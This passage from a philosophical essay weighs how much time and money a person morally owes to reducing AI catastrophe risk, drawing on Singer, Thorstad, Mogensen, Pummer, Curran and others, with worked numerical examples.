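When r is high, there is more danger to remove, but survivors can expect a shorter future because the same danger returns in the next century. These two effects cancel out, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human existence whether the risk is 20% or 2%. Even removing all of this century's risk adds only one century's worth.

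The woman cuts the risk by a fixed amount rather than a fraction, so in this model the cut is worth one ten-millionth of v ÷ r. If the risk is 20% a century, v ÷ r is five centuries. With a steady population, five centuries contain about 12 times as many years of life as the people now alive have left. If every future year counts as much as a present one, her $820 million becomes about $10 billion, which is a big increase but far smaller than multiplying by 10^30 would give.

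The usual reply is that the risk won't stay constant. Perhaps humanity is passing through a dangerous period and will be much safer if it survives. Thorstad agrees that this could make reducing risk enormously valuable again. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 16 centuries, instead of a tenth of a century. If the later risk is only 0.01%, it is worth 160 centuries. But if the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the value drops back to about a tenth of a century. Similarly, if someone has a 20% chance of dying each day this weekend but can expect a long life afterward, they should make great efforts to survive. If the danger lasts all year, they will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the days they have.

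He doubts that the risk will fall that far that soon. New technology created the present dangers, and future technology will be more powerful. Settling other planets would help against asteroids, but probably not against a hostile superintelligence. But in a footnote he sets aside the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. For people worried about AI, this is the most important case. Many of them believe that a properly controlled superintelligence could keep humanity safe for a very long time, though many also doubt that anyone will manage to control it.

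The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies that a safe future needn't be likely, because even a 1% chance of one would make the expected value very high. In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), on his blog Reflective Altruism, Thorstad answers that people can invent endless far-fetched futures, such as one where everyone has to listen to Christmas carols forever, and that nobody should give these a 1% chance without evidence. The safe future also requires several bold claims to be true, including that the risk will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more and stay low for perhaps a million years. Chappell objects that Thorstad is treating his own starting assumptions as the default. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years.

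Nobody can settle this dispute with present evidence, and the woman may not need to. If she cuts the risk by one in ten million, the benefit to people alive today is reason enough to think the work valuable. If she cuts it by one in a trillion, that benefit is worth only $8,200, and the case for a year's work depends on whether a vast future is likely enough to count.

### Tiny chances of saving a great many people

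Some philosophers think people should ignore chances as small as one in ten million. Their standard example is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for a little money and promises in return to use magic to create a thousand quadrillion happy days in another dimension. He is almost certainly lying, but if there is any chance that he isn't, he can promise enough days to make paying him look worthwhile. Most people think handing over the money would be absurd.

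One way out is to treat very small probabilities as zero, but it is hard to decide how small they must be. In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Petra Kosonen recounts that the 18th-century naturalist Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000, the chance that a man of 56 would die on a given day. The philosopher Bradley Monton has proposed 1 in 2 quadrillion. The woman's one in ten million is far below Buffon's threshold and far above Monton's.

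Ignoring small chances also goes badly wrong when many people each have a small chance of preventing a disaster. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and a large number of defence systems, each with a tiny chance of hitting it. They will probably stop it if enough of them fire, but if every operator ignores their own tiny chance, nobody fires and the asteroid hits Earth. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* describes one person making the same mistake. A driver who ignores the tiny risk of each mile will drive 500 miles without a seat belt, even if she agrees that a 500-mile journey is dangerous enough to need one.

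AI risk is more like the asteroid than the mugging. Nobody has any evidence that the mugger has magic powers, and a thousand people paying him would be no more likely to get their happy days than one person would. Many experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% or more, and 10,000 people working together might reduce it noticeably. Each person's chance of preventing the catastrophe is small mainly because so many people share the work, as with voting. The benefit doesn't have to be astronomical either, since the figure of 820 lives includes only people already alive.

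This defence doesn't cover every long shot. Suppose a man spends a year on a theory of safe AI that has a one-in-ten-million chance of being right, and that chance would be no higher if 10,000 people joined him. If catastrophe is otherwise certain and the theory would prevent it if right, he also cuts the risk by one in ten million, but his chance can't be added to other people's to make a large one. The woman should therefore ask what her campaign could achieve if many more people joined. If the answer is still almost nothing, her small chance is closer to the mugger's.

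## The argument that large sacrifices are owed

A year's work that would save 820 lives on average is clearly a good thing to do, but it is harder to say whether refusing to do it would be wrong. The best-known argument that it would be comes from the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. By November 1971, poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people from East Bengal into destitute refugees. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) complained that hardly anyone in richer countries had given large sums, written to their representatives or demonstrated in the streets.

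His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. By giving to famine relief, we can prevent such suffering and death without a comparable sacrifice.
4. So we ought to give, and it is wrong not to.

To support the second premise, Singer imagines walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. He ought to wade in and pull the child out, because getting his clothes muddy matters very little compared with the child's death.

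That premise is his stronger principle, under which a person might have to keep giving until another pound would cause her family as much suffering as it prevented in Bengal. Singer accepts that, with the world as it is, we ought to work full-time to relieve great suffering, with allowances for things like exhaustion that would make us less effective. His weaker principle requires us to prevent something very bad only when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. It would rule out buying new clothes just to look well dressed, but perhaps not paying for a daughter's music lessons. Singer says his argument depends only on this weaker version, which he thinks would still transform how people in rich countries live.

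The pond case supports the weaker principle much better than the stronger one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* points out that an argument for giving up nearly everything would have to start from a case where someone obviously must lose both legs to save the child, or die to save two children. Most people don't find either duty obvious.

### The same argument about AI

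MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021), in *The moral case for long-term thinking*, apply similar reasoning to the long-term future. They include guiding the development of AI among the efforts that we are morally required to take up, because the benefits are large and the personal costs comparatively small. For a woman considering a year of full-time work on AI risk, the argument would be:

1. An AI catastrophe would be very bad.
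2. Her work would make it less likely.
3. The work would cost her far less than the average benefit to others.
4. If a person can make something very bad less likely at a cost far below the average benefit, she ought to do it.
5. So she ought to do the work.

In the invented example, the third premise is easily true, since she gives up $60,000 in pay and saves 820 living people on average. The fourth premise is close to Singer's stronger principle and nearly as demanding. After one year she would owe another, and so on as long as the benefit remained much larger than the cost.

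Under the weaker principle, she would owe only what she could give up without losing anything morally significant. That probably includes a letter, a monthly phone call and some of the money she spends on things she hardly notices, but not a career she values or time with her children at bedtime. The pond example doesn't establish a principle that would require her to give those up.

### Rescue and general help

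Some philosophers think the pond example shows even less than this, because they see rescuing someone in front of you as a separate duty from helping the needy in general. Violetta Igneski, in *Rescue and the Duty to Aid* (2001), calls the first a "perfect" duty and the second an "imperfect" one. Both are binding, but an imperfect duty usually leaves a person some freedom over when and how much to help.

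Fiona Woollard defends the distinction with a case in which you are hurrying to make a donation that can't wait and will save two lives, when you see a child drowning. If rescue were just one way of doing good, you should leave the child and make the donation, but many people think that would be wrong. *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* uses a similar case, in which an aid worker will miss the weekly plane to a famine if he stops to help. It explains the duty to rescue as a duty of justice, which arises when rescuer and victim physically encounter each other and gives the victim a right to be saved. Frances Kamm also argues that distance can matter morally.

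According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Singer, Peter Unger, Shelly Kagan and Theron Pummer deny that such differences weaken the duty to help strangers, though the encyclopedia also cites Kagan for the idea that rescue is a separate duty. Unger thinks people react more strongly to the drowning child because the child's need is conspicuous, and that this has no moral importance. Both sides rely heavily on intuitions about imaginary cases. Igneski criticizes Pummer for this in her review of *The Rules of Rescue* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, saying his explanations are of limited value to readers who don't share his intuitions.

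AI risk doesn't fit neatly on either side. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the woman's neighbours and her own children, so distance is hardly the problem. If her work prevented it, she would save everyone, including many people she can name. But she never meets anyone in immediate danger whom she can simply rescue. If Igneski and Woollard are right, her duty to reduce AI risk is probably the looser kind, and she might already fulfil it by spending every Saturday at a hospice. If Singer is right, it would be wrong for her to choose the hospice when she could do far more good elsewhere for a similar sacrifice.

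### One chance in ten million

If wading into the pond had only a one-in-ten-million chance of saving the child, nobody would think you had to ruin an expensive suit. The woman's chance of preventing an AI catastrophe is just as small. Her work is valuable only because that chance applies to 8.2 billion people, so the argument depends on adding up a tiny benefit to each of them.

Contractualists object to this kind of adding up. They think an act is right if it can be justified to each affected person individually. The woman's year of work is worth only about $1 to each person, but it costs her $60,000. She would therefore have more reason to complain about being morally required to do it than any other person would have to complain if she refused. Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* argues that contractualism is largely incompatible with longtermism. The same reasoning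 could undermine the argument about AI even if that argument counts only people alive today.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, reply that this would excuse too much. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could expect to make very little difference to any other particular person, as could someone deciding whether to vote or join an important protest. Yet at least some of them clearly have a duty to act, and the natural explanation is that so much is at stake. Greaves and MacAskill admit that none of these people would pass up a chance to save many identified people by acting. If the woman is leaving an ordinary office job, neither would she, so the examples fit her case fairly well.

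The Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen gives a clearer example in *Staking Our Future*. A health service can either save one patient dying of a disease or vaccinate the whole population against it. If small chances could never add up to outweigh one person's certain benefit, the service would have to save the patient even if the vaccine would save billions. That is very hard to believe. A chance of one in ten million may weaken the woman's duty, but a small chance alone can't remove it.

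### When other people could help

Singer thinks a passer-by owes the drowning child just as much if other people are standing around doing nothing. He considers the objection that nobody has to give more than £5, because the refugees would have enough if everyone gave that much. He answers that this would follow only if everyone did give £5, and they won't. Defenders of the fair-share view, who think a person owes only what she would owe if everyone did their part, find the objection more convincing.

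*The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* defends a middle position. When several people could help, they owe the rescue as a group until a fair procedure gives each of them a share. Someone who has done her share has a reason, and sometimes a duty, to make up for those who refuse, but the victim can't demand this of her as a matter of justice. Nobody has divided the work of reducing AI risk into shares, so the woman has no assigned share to go by.

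Singer does take other people's help into account if they actually give it. Those who give later can see how much is still needed, and they owe no more than that. Large funders are now giving much more to AI safety, so even on Singer's principle a teacher may owe less to that cause than she did two years ago, though she might owe the money to another.

People are also causing the danger from AI, whereas nobody pushed the child into the pond. That difference gives bystanders little excuse for not helping. Singer thought strangers had to help the refugees in his example, even though a civil war had helped to displace them. If a man pushes a child into a pond and walks away, a passer-by still has to wade in, although the man should pay for the passer-by's ruined clothes.

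Disagreement about what helps is a bigger problem. The passer-by knows that pulling the child out will do good, but someone who joins an AI campaign may not know whether it will help or do harm. If she is more likely to do harm than good, the second premise of the AI argument is false and she has no duty to join. She may still have a duty to spend some time finding out which efforts help, or to give to a cause where the results are clearer.

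Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. Counting only people alive today, that would save 82,000 lives on average, at about $12,000 each. A malaria charity that saves a life for $5,000 would save more than twice as many with the same money. They offer the one-in-100,000 chance as a lower bound, so AI work may be much better than this. But someone who accepts Singer's principle and uses the lower bound as their estimate should give a lot to malaria charities and nothing to AI safety.

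### From best to required

Even if reducing AI risk is the best thing a person can do, it may not be a duty. Greaves and MacAskill try to connect what is best with what is required in their stakes-sensitivity argument. They first claim that a person ought to choose a near-best option when a great deal is at stake, she would not have to do anything seriously wrong, and her own sacrifice would be comparatively minor. They then claim that some of our most important decisions meet these conditions, largely because the future could contain so many people.

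They compare the first claim to Singer's weaker principle. It allows for permissions that no stakes can override, such as the permission to save one's own child. But they think war can override many ordinary permissions, including those to live with one's family or avoid serious danger.

They think their argument is clearest for someone choosing a career or deciding where to give money she has already set aside for others. They admit that it is less clear how much she should set aside, and say only that even if morality's demands have a limit, the vast majority of people in rich countries are nowhere near it. So a woman could accept the whole argument, move her usual donation from a museum to AI safety, and still not know whether she should double it.

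Mogensen denies that high stakes always settle what we ought to do. In an example he takes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a man is trapped under equipment at a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. Many people think we should rescue him however many viewers there are, even though the total enjoyment of enough viewers would outweigh his relief. The example doesn't justify ignoring AI risk, because a catastrophe would kill people, and Mogensen agrees that this isn't the main difficulty with the argument.

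Mogensen's main objection is about people who don't exist yet. In one example, a woman named Hiroko has an infection, and if she conceives now, her child will be blind. If she waits a year, she will have a different child, who will be able to see. Mogensen thinks it would be better to wait, but argues that she may have no duty to, since the blind child would not otherwise have existed.

To explain how this could be true, he points out that a reason can justify an act without requiring it. You may break a lunch date to save a stranger's life at great risk to yourself. You may also stay at home playing video games instead of taking that risk. But you may not break the lunch date to play video games. So the chance to save the stranger can justify breaking a promise, but it doesn't require you to take the risk. If the happiness of possible future people is a reason of this kind, it could justify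 an activist's missing a friend's wedding, but it could never require anyone to become an activist.

Philosophers were still arguing about this in 2025 and 2026. Charlotte Unruh, in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, argues that the duty to help is inherently limited. On her view, people should help others often enough, but they have no general duty to choose what is best for others, even when doing so would take little effort or sacrifice. In *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, Chappell replies by imagining that someone is drowning and your finger is on a button that would send a robot lifeguard. Chappell argues that you could hardly refuse to press it because the cause you care about is music. Some people might allow you to press a second button that supports the arts instead, but not if the first would prevent a genocide.

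The example is convincing, but pressing a button requires no sacrifice, so the example can't show how much of her life a person has to give up. Chappell also argues that good people want to know what they have most reason to do, not just the least they can get away with. That seems right and may well persuade someone to do more, but it doesn't show that a person who does less has failed in a duty.

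Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, argues that people who are likely enough to exist in the distant future already have rights against us, though weaker ones than living people have. On his view, if we choose trivial benefits for ourselves over preventing terrible climate damage in two thousand years, we wrong the people of that time as soon as we make the choice, even if a later generation fixes the problem. He concludes that the long-term future should be one of our main moral priorities, but not that it matters more than anything else.

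The argument about people alive today doesn't depend on who is right here, because they already exist and an AI catastrophe would kill them. The argument does depend on how much the woman's work reduces the risk. Saving 820 lives on average makes the stakes high, but if she cuts the risk by only one in a trillion, a duty to people alive today could hardly require her to give up a year's pay.

### People who build AI or profit from it

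An engineer who makes AI more capable may owe much more than a teacher who has nothing to do with it. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim*, an essay on LessWrong, compares this kind of difference to everyday life, where people have a strong responsibility to clean up their own messes and a weaker one to help with other problems. If the engineer's work raises the risk by one in ten million, it kills 820 people on average. Someone who rejects Singer's argument and believes that we owe strangers nothing except not to harm them could still think she has to stop this work.

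Stopping could cost the engineer a fortune, but that is a weaker excuse for her than for the teacher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that duties not to harm people can require us to give up gains. If a man can make money only by telling a lie, he has to do without the money. Likewise, if the engineer's work wrongly endangers other people, she can't defend it by pointing to the salary she would lose.

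She might answer that everyone imposes small risks on others, for instance by driving. But most people who face the risk from traffic also benefit from roads, and one person's driving doesn't, on average, kill hundreds of people a year. She has a better defence if she can show that her work makes a catastrophe less likely, as Joe Carlsmith hopes his work at Anthropic does.

Bernard Williams described a similar choice. George, a chemist who strongly objects to chemical and biological weapons, can get a job developing them. If he refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and develop the weapons sooner. If only results mattered, George would have to accept, a conclusion Williams thought absurd. George may well believe that accepting would be wrong because nobody should help make such weapons.

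A safety researcher offered a job at an AI company can face the same conflict between reducing the danger and refusing to take part in it. Her reason to refuse is probably stronger if the job is to train more powerful models than if it is to test them for dangerous behaviour. Anyone who thinks she should take either job to limit the damage needs to explain why George should take his too, or why her case is different.

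People who profit from AI without building it are harder to judge. A small shareholder usually has almost no effect on what a company does, so she causes very little of the risk. But if her gains come from endangering people who never agreed to it, those people seem to have some claim on the money. An Anthropic employee who gives shares to reduce AI risk may then be repaying a debt more than making a gift, particularly if his own work added to the danger. If the teacher's pension fund made her a few hundred dollars from AI companies, by this reasoning she might owe that money, but she would not have to devote her career to reducing the risk.

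## The arguments for a limit on sacrifice

Singer's stronger principle requires people to work on AI risk year after year and to spend their evenings on whatever else would do some good. Many philosophers treat this as a reason to reject the principle. According to this "demandingness objection", a moral theory is mistaken if it requires too much sacrifice.

### No evenings off

Arguments for a limit on sacrifice are usually aimed at consequentialism, the family of views on which the right act is always the one with the best results for everyone. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, spending an evening watching television is wrong if you could do more good at a food bank, and going to the food bank is wrong if you could do still more by delivering medical aid in Africa. Consequentialism would also require you to die whenever that would save two strangers. Other theories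 face the same objection. W. D. Ross recognised separate duties not to kill, lie or break promises, but he thought that anyone keeping them had to do as much good as possible.

One reply is that these theories require less than they seem to. People know far more about how to help their families than how to help strangers, so they may do the most good close to home. They may also do more good over a lifetime by following a modest rule they will keep than a severe one they will abandon. This is partly true, but a well-off person can't seriously doubt that $1,000 would do more for starving people than for his own household. The best rule he could keep might still be severe, particularly if few other people are helping. The point about knowledge is stronger for AI risk, because many campaigners can't tell whether they are helping. But that is a reason to choose the work more carefully or to give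 to a malaria charity instead, and it doesn't justify doing less.

The other reply is to accept the demands. Shelly Kagan argued in 1989 that every moral view includes some duty to promote the good, and that nobody has justified the exceptions people make for themselves. On his view, people who do less than the best are at fault, and their failure doesn't show that the theory demands too much. A harsher version is that comfortable people defend the exceptions because they want to stay comfortable. But Kagan's argument works only if the exceptions need a deeper justification, and most people are probably more certain that they needn't die to save two strangers than they are of any theory that could explain why.

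David Sobel doubts that the objection is fair. If morality lets a rich man keep his money, a child may die of malaria, which is a far greater cost than the rich man would have borne. A lenient theory is therefore very demanding for the people left without help. Sobel argues that anyone who counts only the giver's costs has already assumed that a claim to refuse help is stronger than a claim to receive it, which consequentialists deny. The encyclopedia answers that a duty applies to the person who has to act, so only her costs can make it too demanding. That explains how philosophers use the word "demanding", but it won't persuade anyone who thinks the child's death should count equally. Defenders of a limit do better to say where it lies and show that the result is believable.

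### How much more your own life may count

Bernard Williams objected to more than the size of the sacrifice. He argued that if only results matter, a person must treat the projects that make her who she is as no more important than anyone else's, and drop them whenever doing so would produce a better overall result. Williams called this a loss of integrity. In his example, a chemist named George would have to set aside one of his deepest convictions and join a weapons programme because he could slow it down.

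This argument describes a real loss, but it is a poor guide to how much to give. George thinks that taking the job would be wrong, so his case is partly about what morality forbids, not just how much it demands. A moral theory can also demand too much without threatening anyone's identity, for instance by never letting a person relax. Integrity can support giving everything as easily as giving little. Worley built his life around protecting the world, so for 25 years his integrity was a reason to carry on.

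Samuel Scheffler proposed something closer to a rule in 1982. He argued that people naturally care more about their own lives than an impartial observer would, and that morality should leave room for this. He therefore gave each person an agent-centred prerogative, a permission to give her own interests more weight than those of strangers. Mogensen, in *Moral demands and the far future*, writes the simplest version as a formula. An act is a duty only if it produces the highest value of

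V = u + (1 ÷ k) × (the total welfare of everyone else)

where u is the person's own welfare and k is how many times more it counts than a stranger's. If k is 10, she may keep a benefit for herself unless strangers would gain more than ten times as much from it. She may also give it away, because the prerogative only permits her to favour herself.

It is hard to choose k, because a low value still requires her to give up a great deal, while a high value lets her ignore people she could easily save. One solution is to make k grow with the size of the sacrifice. In the encyclopedia's example, a person might have to accept a headache if others would gain more than five times what she loses, but have to lose her legs only if they would gain more than 20 or 30 times what she loses.

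A prerogative also needs firm duties not to harm people. If killing were no worse than letting die, a woman who may let two strangers die to save herself could also kill them to save herself. An engineer whose work endangers others therefore can't excuse it just by giving her own interests extra weight. People also owe more to those close to them. If a mother may give her own interests ten times the weight of a stranger's, but her duty to her child is five times as strong as her duty to a stranger, she may give her interests only twice the weight of her child's.

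Even with a weight of ten, the woman who is thinking of giving up $60,000 in pay would have little excuse to keep it. At $10 million a life, that loss is worth 0.006 of her own life. If her year's work saves 820 people on average, it does others about 137,000 times as much good as it costs her, so she would need a k of at least 137,000 to justify refusing. With a weight that high, she could also let a stranger die whenever saving him carried more than a 1-in-137,000 risk to her own life, roughly the risk of driving 3,650 miles, and few people would accept that. With a weight of ten, she could justify refusing only if her year's work cut the risk of catastrophe by less than about one in 137 billion.

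### Doing one's share

Liam Murphy proposes a different limit, the fair-share view. He thinks morality can't require a person to end up worse off than she would be if everyone did their part from now on. If others refuse, they remain responsible for their share, and she doesn't have to take it on.

Jones's spending model gives a rough idea of what such a share might be, though he built it to estimate what people should spend for their own benefit. Its recommended rates, 8.1% and 15.8% of income, fall on either side of the 10% that some donors pledge. At those rates, a woman earning $60,000 could keep her job and would owe between about $4,900 and $9,500 a year.

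But suppose two people could save a stranger's life by paying $10 each, and one of them refuses. On the fair-share view, the other has no duty to pay the full $20, even though the stranger will die, which is very hard to accept. The view also doesn't limit how much someone must sacrifice when no one else can help. If two people are drowning and only one passer-by could save them, but he would die doing so, his fair share is still the whole rescue.

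Both problems matter for campaigns. If a group needs ten volunteers and only six turn up, an extra evening from each of the six might keep it going. A volunteer who could easily spare the evening would have a weak excuse if she said she had already done her share. If she would lose her job by helping, other people's absence would be a much better excuse, but mostly because she would be giving up so much.

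### Running one's own life

Losing control over one's own life can be a sacrifice even if it involves little pain or lost money. Seana Shiffrin and Theron Pummer think that people have a claim to decide the main course of their own lives. For example, a woman might be equally happy and equally well paid as a music teacher or a policy researcher, but help others slightly more as a researcher. Because the research job would not lower her welfare, the extra weight Scheffler lets her give her own welfare would not justify refusing it. But if choosing her own career matters in itself, she is still permitted to teach music.

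This is a convincing reason to think that people have no duty to change jobs whenever they could be more useful elsewhere. It is less convincing if the policy job would save 820 more people a year, because the freedom to choose must then matter more than those lives, not just more than a slight advantage. It also justifies freedom in large decisions much better than in small ones, since spending an hour writing to a senator doesn't change the course of anyone's life.

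### One pond after another

Singer's passer-by saves one child from a pond and goes home in wet clothes, but a donor who saves one life can immediately save another. Each rescue is a small sacrifice, but together they could take up her whole life.

A fixed weight doesn't limit her total sacrifice, because if every rescue does ten times as much good as it costs, so do a thousand rescues together. A lifetime limit, after which she owes nothing more, would permit her to let a child drown to save $1 once she had reached it.

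Pummer lets the weight people may give their own interests rise with what they have already given up. Suppose a woman can give $1,000 as often as she likes, and each gift does others 15 times as much good as the money would do her. At first she may count her own interests up to 10 times as much as other people's, and this limit rises by one with each gift. She must make the first gift because 15 is more than 10, and the fifth because 15 is more than 14. By the sixth, the limit has reached 15, so she may stop. If she then passes a drowning child, she still has to rescue him, because his life matters vastly more than 15 times as much as the cost of cleaning her clothes.

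The same idea can work in reverse, so someone who has wrongly favoured himself for decades may have a weaker excuse than other people. The encyclopedia suggests that this may be why many people feel at retirement that they should give something back.

Pummer's rising ratio is the most believable of these limits, because it counts past sacrifices without excusing anyone from an easy rescue. But how much a person must give depends heavily on how fast the ratio rises. If each $1,000 gift did 1,000 times as much good as it cost, the same woman would owe 990 gifts, or $990,000. A faster rise would let her stop sooner, but would also excuse her from more rescues that seem clearly required.

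Douglas Portmore also looks at a whole life, but he asks what it is rational to do. He thinks that self-interest and concern for others weigh about equally overall, so a reasonable life balances them. A woman can volunteer today and relax tomorrow, or the reverse. Many people already think about a busy month this way, but Portmore's view has odd results at the extremes. It implies that a person who dies to save two others acts irrationally, and so does someone who lives like a saint, even though almost all of the saint's good deeds are rational taken separately. Balancing over a lifetime is also less useful against a danger that may arrive soon, since someone who puts off volunteering until retirement may be too late.

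Elizabeth Harman, whose example of the mother of 14 appeared earlier, suggests that declining to make a sacrifice can be a mistake without being morally wrong. The woman with the office job may have most reason, all things considered, to spend the year on AI risk. In that case, staying in her job would be a mistake, but she would do nothing wrong because leaving would require her to give up so much. Critics answer that turning down a heroic act needn't be a mistake. Still, Harman's description probably fits many people who believe they should do more about AI but don't feel like wrongdoers.

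### Ten quadrillion people

Philosophers mostly developed these limits by considering rich and poor people who are alive at the same time. Mogensen argues that several of the limits fail if future people count too. He starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that there will be at least 10^16 (ten quadrillion) future lives if at least a billion people are alive at any time over the next billion years and each lives for about a century.

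Suppose a man could cut the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or one in 100 million, but only by dying. On average, his death would add 100 million lives to the future. Under Scheffler's prerogative, he may refuse only if k is more than 100 million. Bostrom also considers a 1% chance that people spread to the stars and run minds on computers. So many future lives would then be at stake that k would have to be more than 10^20 to excuse the man from dying for a far smaller cut in the risk.

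A weight that large is absurd in other cases. Mogensen points out that a person with that weight would be allowed to refuse a risk much smaller than that of driving to the supermarket, even if taking it were certain to save billions of lives. If driving causes one death per 500 million miles, she would be allowed to refuse to drive 100 yards to save everyone now alive.

The table applies the same reasoning to the woman's year of work and shows the weight she would need to excuse herself from losing $60,000.

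| The year cuts the risk by | k if only people alive today count | k if 10^16 future people count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 137,000 | 167 billion |
| 1 in 10 billion | 137 | 167 million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1.4 | 1.7 million |

These results hold only if the future is both long and fairly safe. In Thorstad's simplest model, with a 20% risk of extinction every century, future people raise the stakes only about twelvefold. The man who could cut the risk by dying would then need a k of about 1,000, compared with 82 if only people alive today counted.

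### Saving 97% of everything

Economists faced a similar problem long before philosophers did. In 1928 Frank Ramsey asked how much of its output a country should save if it cared equally about every generation. Mogensen uses a simple version in which every generation is the same size and everyone within a generation is equally rich. In this version, r is the return on savings, d is the yearly risk of extinction, and n is the aversion to inequality, or how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer.

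1. Saving a little more now lets people spend more later, but an extra dollar is worth less to richer descendants, and there may not be any. These effects balance when spending grows by (r − d) ÷ n a year.
2. If people save a share s of output, their wealth grows by s × r a year.
3. Wealth and spending have to grow together, so s = (r − d) ÷ (n × r).

With a 4% return, a 0.1% risk of extinction and n at 1, the share to save is 0.039 ÷ 0.04, or about 97%, which leaves people 3% to live on.

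One way to avoid this is to care less about people simply because they will live later. But even a discount of 1% a year makes a one-in-a-million risk of death to one person now about as bad as 4 quadrillion deaths 5,000 years from now. Another way is to raise n, since future people will probably be richer. At n = 2 the share falls to about 49%. But then someone who spends $36,000 a year would have to give up as much as half of that to stop a person who lives on $360 a year from losing 1% of it. Mogensen (2019), in *What does the future ask of us?*, compares this to pushing down a bump in a carpet and having it come up somewhere else.

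The model is crude, and Nicholas Stern objects that the share falls a lot if productivity also rises for other reasons. James Mirrlees tried to make it more realistic and still got savings of up to 50%. Mogensen uses the 97% figure mainly to argue against the philosopher Elizabeth Ashford, not to recommend how much anyone should save. Ashford defends demanding moral theories by arguing that morality is so demanding because we live in a "constant emergency situation", in which some people always urgently need help and richer people can always give it. She thinks the same theories would leave people free to get on with their lives in a better world.

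Mogensen replies that the people in the savings model have no emergency. Nobody is poor while a neighbour is rich, and the economy is growing. Every generation still has to hand nearly everything to its descendants, because savings are so productive. This is a good reply to Ashford's general claim, but she can still say that AI risk is an emergency, which it plainly is if Christiano's estimates are roughly right. People accept duties in an emergency that they would reject in normal times. York (2024), in *Moral Demandingness and Modal Demandingness*, argues that we should usually judge how demanding a theory is by looking at other possible worlds as well as ours, and that even common-sense morality may then be very demanding.

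### Which limits survive

The far future also reverses the effect of the fair-share view, under which a person owes what she would owe if everyone complied. Full compliance reduces each person's share of the work of ending poverty, but it increases what each person owes to the far future. In the savings model, the extreme share results from everyone doing their part, because savings keep growing only if no later generation spends them. Similarly, preventing extinction now may secure a very long future if our descendants will be careful, but it gains relatively little if they will be reckless.

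She might answer that past generations didn't comply either, since they built nuclear weapons and left us weak institutions, so we shouldn't have to make up for their failures. But Murphy's reason for not picking up other people's share is that they can still do it themselves, which isn't true of people who have died.

If only people alive today count, the fair-share view becomes appealing again, because more helpers mean less work for each. Weights and rising ratios also give usable answers, though some are demanding. With a weight of ten, the woman need not give up a year to cut the risk by one in a trillion, but she must if it would cut the risk by one in ten million. Sobel's argument becomes stronger too. If she does nothing and nobody else prevents a catastrophe, the people who die already exist and have an obvious complaint. By contrast, most of the future people in Mogensen's calculations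 would never exist, or different people would exist instead, so it is hard to find anyone among them whom a lenient theory burdens.

If ten quadrillion future people count, a limit on sacrifice is safe only if it holds however many lives are at stake. Some philosophers think that nobody ever has to accept being tortured to death, no matter how many people that would save. In principle, a lifetime limit or the freedom to choose a career could be absolute in the same way. But an absolute limit also applies when success is certain, so the woman could refuse to change jobs even if changing would definitely save everyone on Earth. A right to refuse is believable for torture, and perhaps for death, but not for a change of job. She can keep her ordinary career only if Mogensen's numbers are wrong, or if it is a mistake to add up tiny chances for so many people.

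### Claims that don't add up

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, argues that it is often a mistake to add up different people's harms. In her example, which resembles Scanlon's interrupted World Cup match, a bystander has to stop a train before it hits an unconscious man, however many passengers this makes late. A delay is too minor to be weighed against a death, but some lesser harms are serious enough. Saving ten people from paralysis, for instance, can outweigh saving one person from death.

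Curran suggests testing which harms can compete by asking whether someone could decently refuse to bear the smaller harm when bearing it would spare another person the larger one. For example, if Harry sees a child choking on the far side of a fairly dangerous road, he clearly has to cross, even though there is a tiny risk that a car will kill him. So a tiny risk of death can't compete with the child's near-certain death.

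Curran applies this to AI with the example of Arthur, a philanthropist who can either pay to treat ten patients who will otherwise die or fund AI security research for a country of 100 million people. Each person in the country faces a one-in-a-million risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. The research would halve that risk, saving 50 lives on average. Curran concludes that someone sceptical of adding up small claims should think Arthur ought to treat the patients, because the research would raise each person's chance of surviving by only five in ten million.

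If a disease strikes people separately, Arthur could expect about 50 of those who would otherwise die to survive because of his donation to research, and each of them has as strong a claim to his help as a patient does. But an AI catastrophe would kill all 100 million people or nobody, and his donation will almost certainly change nothing, so he can't tell the ten patients that he expects to save 50 other people instead. Each person's claim is weak because Arthur reduces the risk so little, even if the risk itself is high.

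By the same reasoning, a government might have to treat one patient and neglect a volcano above a city of 10 million. Curran agrees that this would be hard to accept, but answers that a government can expect a whole programme of disaster protection to save somebody eventually, even if no single project will. If we should judge the whole programme, though, the case for a campaign against AI risk also looks stronger. The woman's year cuts each person's risk by 1 in 10 million, which fails the test. At that rate, 10,000 campaigners would cut it by 1 in 1,000, and it is much less clear that Harry would have to cross the road if he had a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying.

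Curran's argument also doesn't give the woman permission to spend her $60,000 on herself. It is about which other people have the stronger claim to her help, and it implies that her money should go to the ten patients instead of to AI research. Curran allows that some readers will take the argument's conclusions as a reason to reject limits on adding up claims, and she suspects that no theory can both stop the train and let us deal with catastrophic risks.

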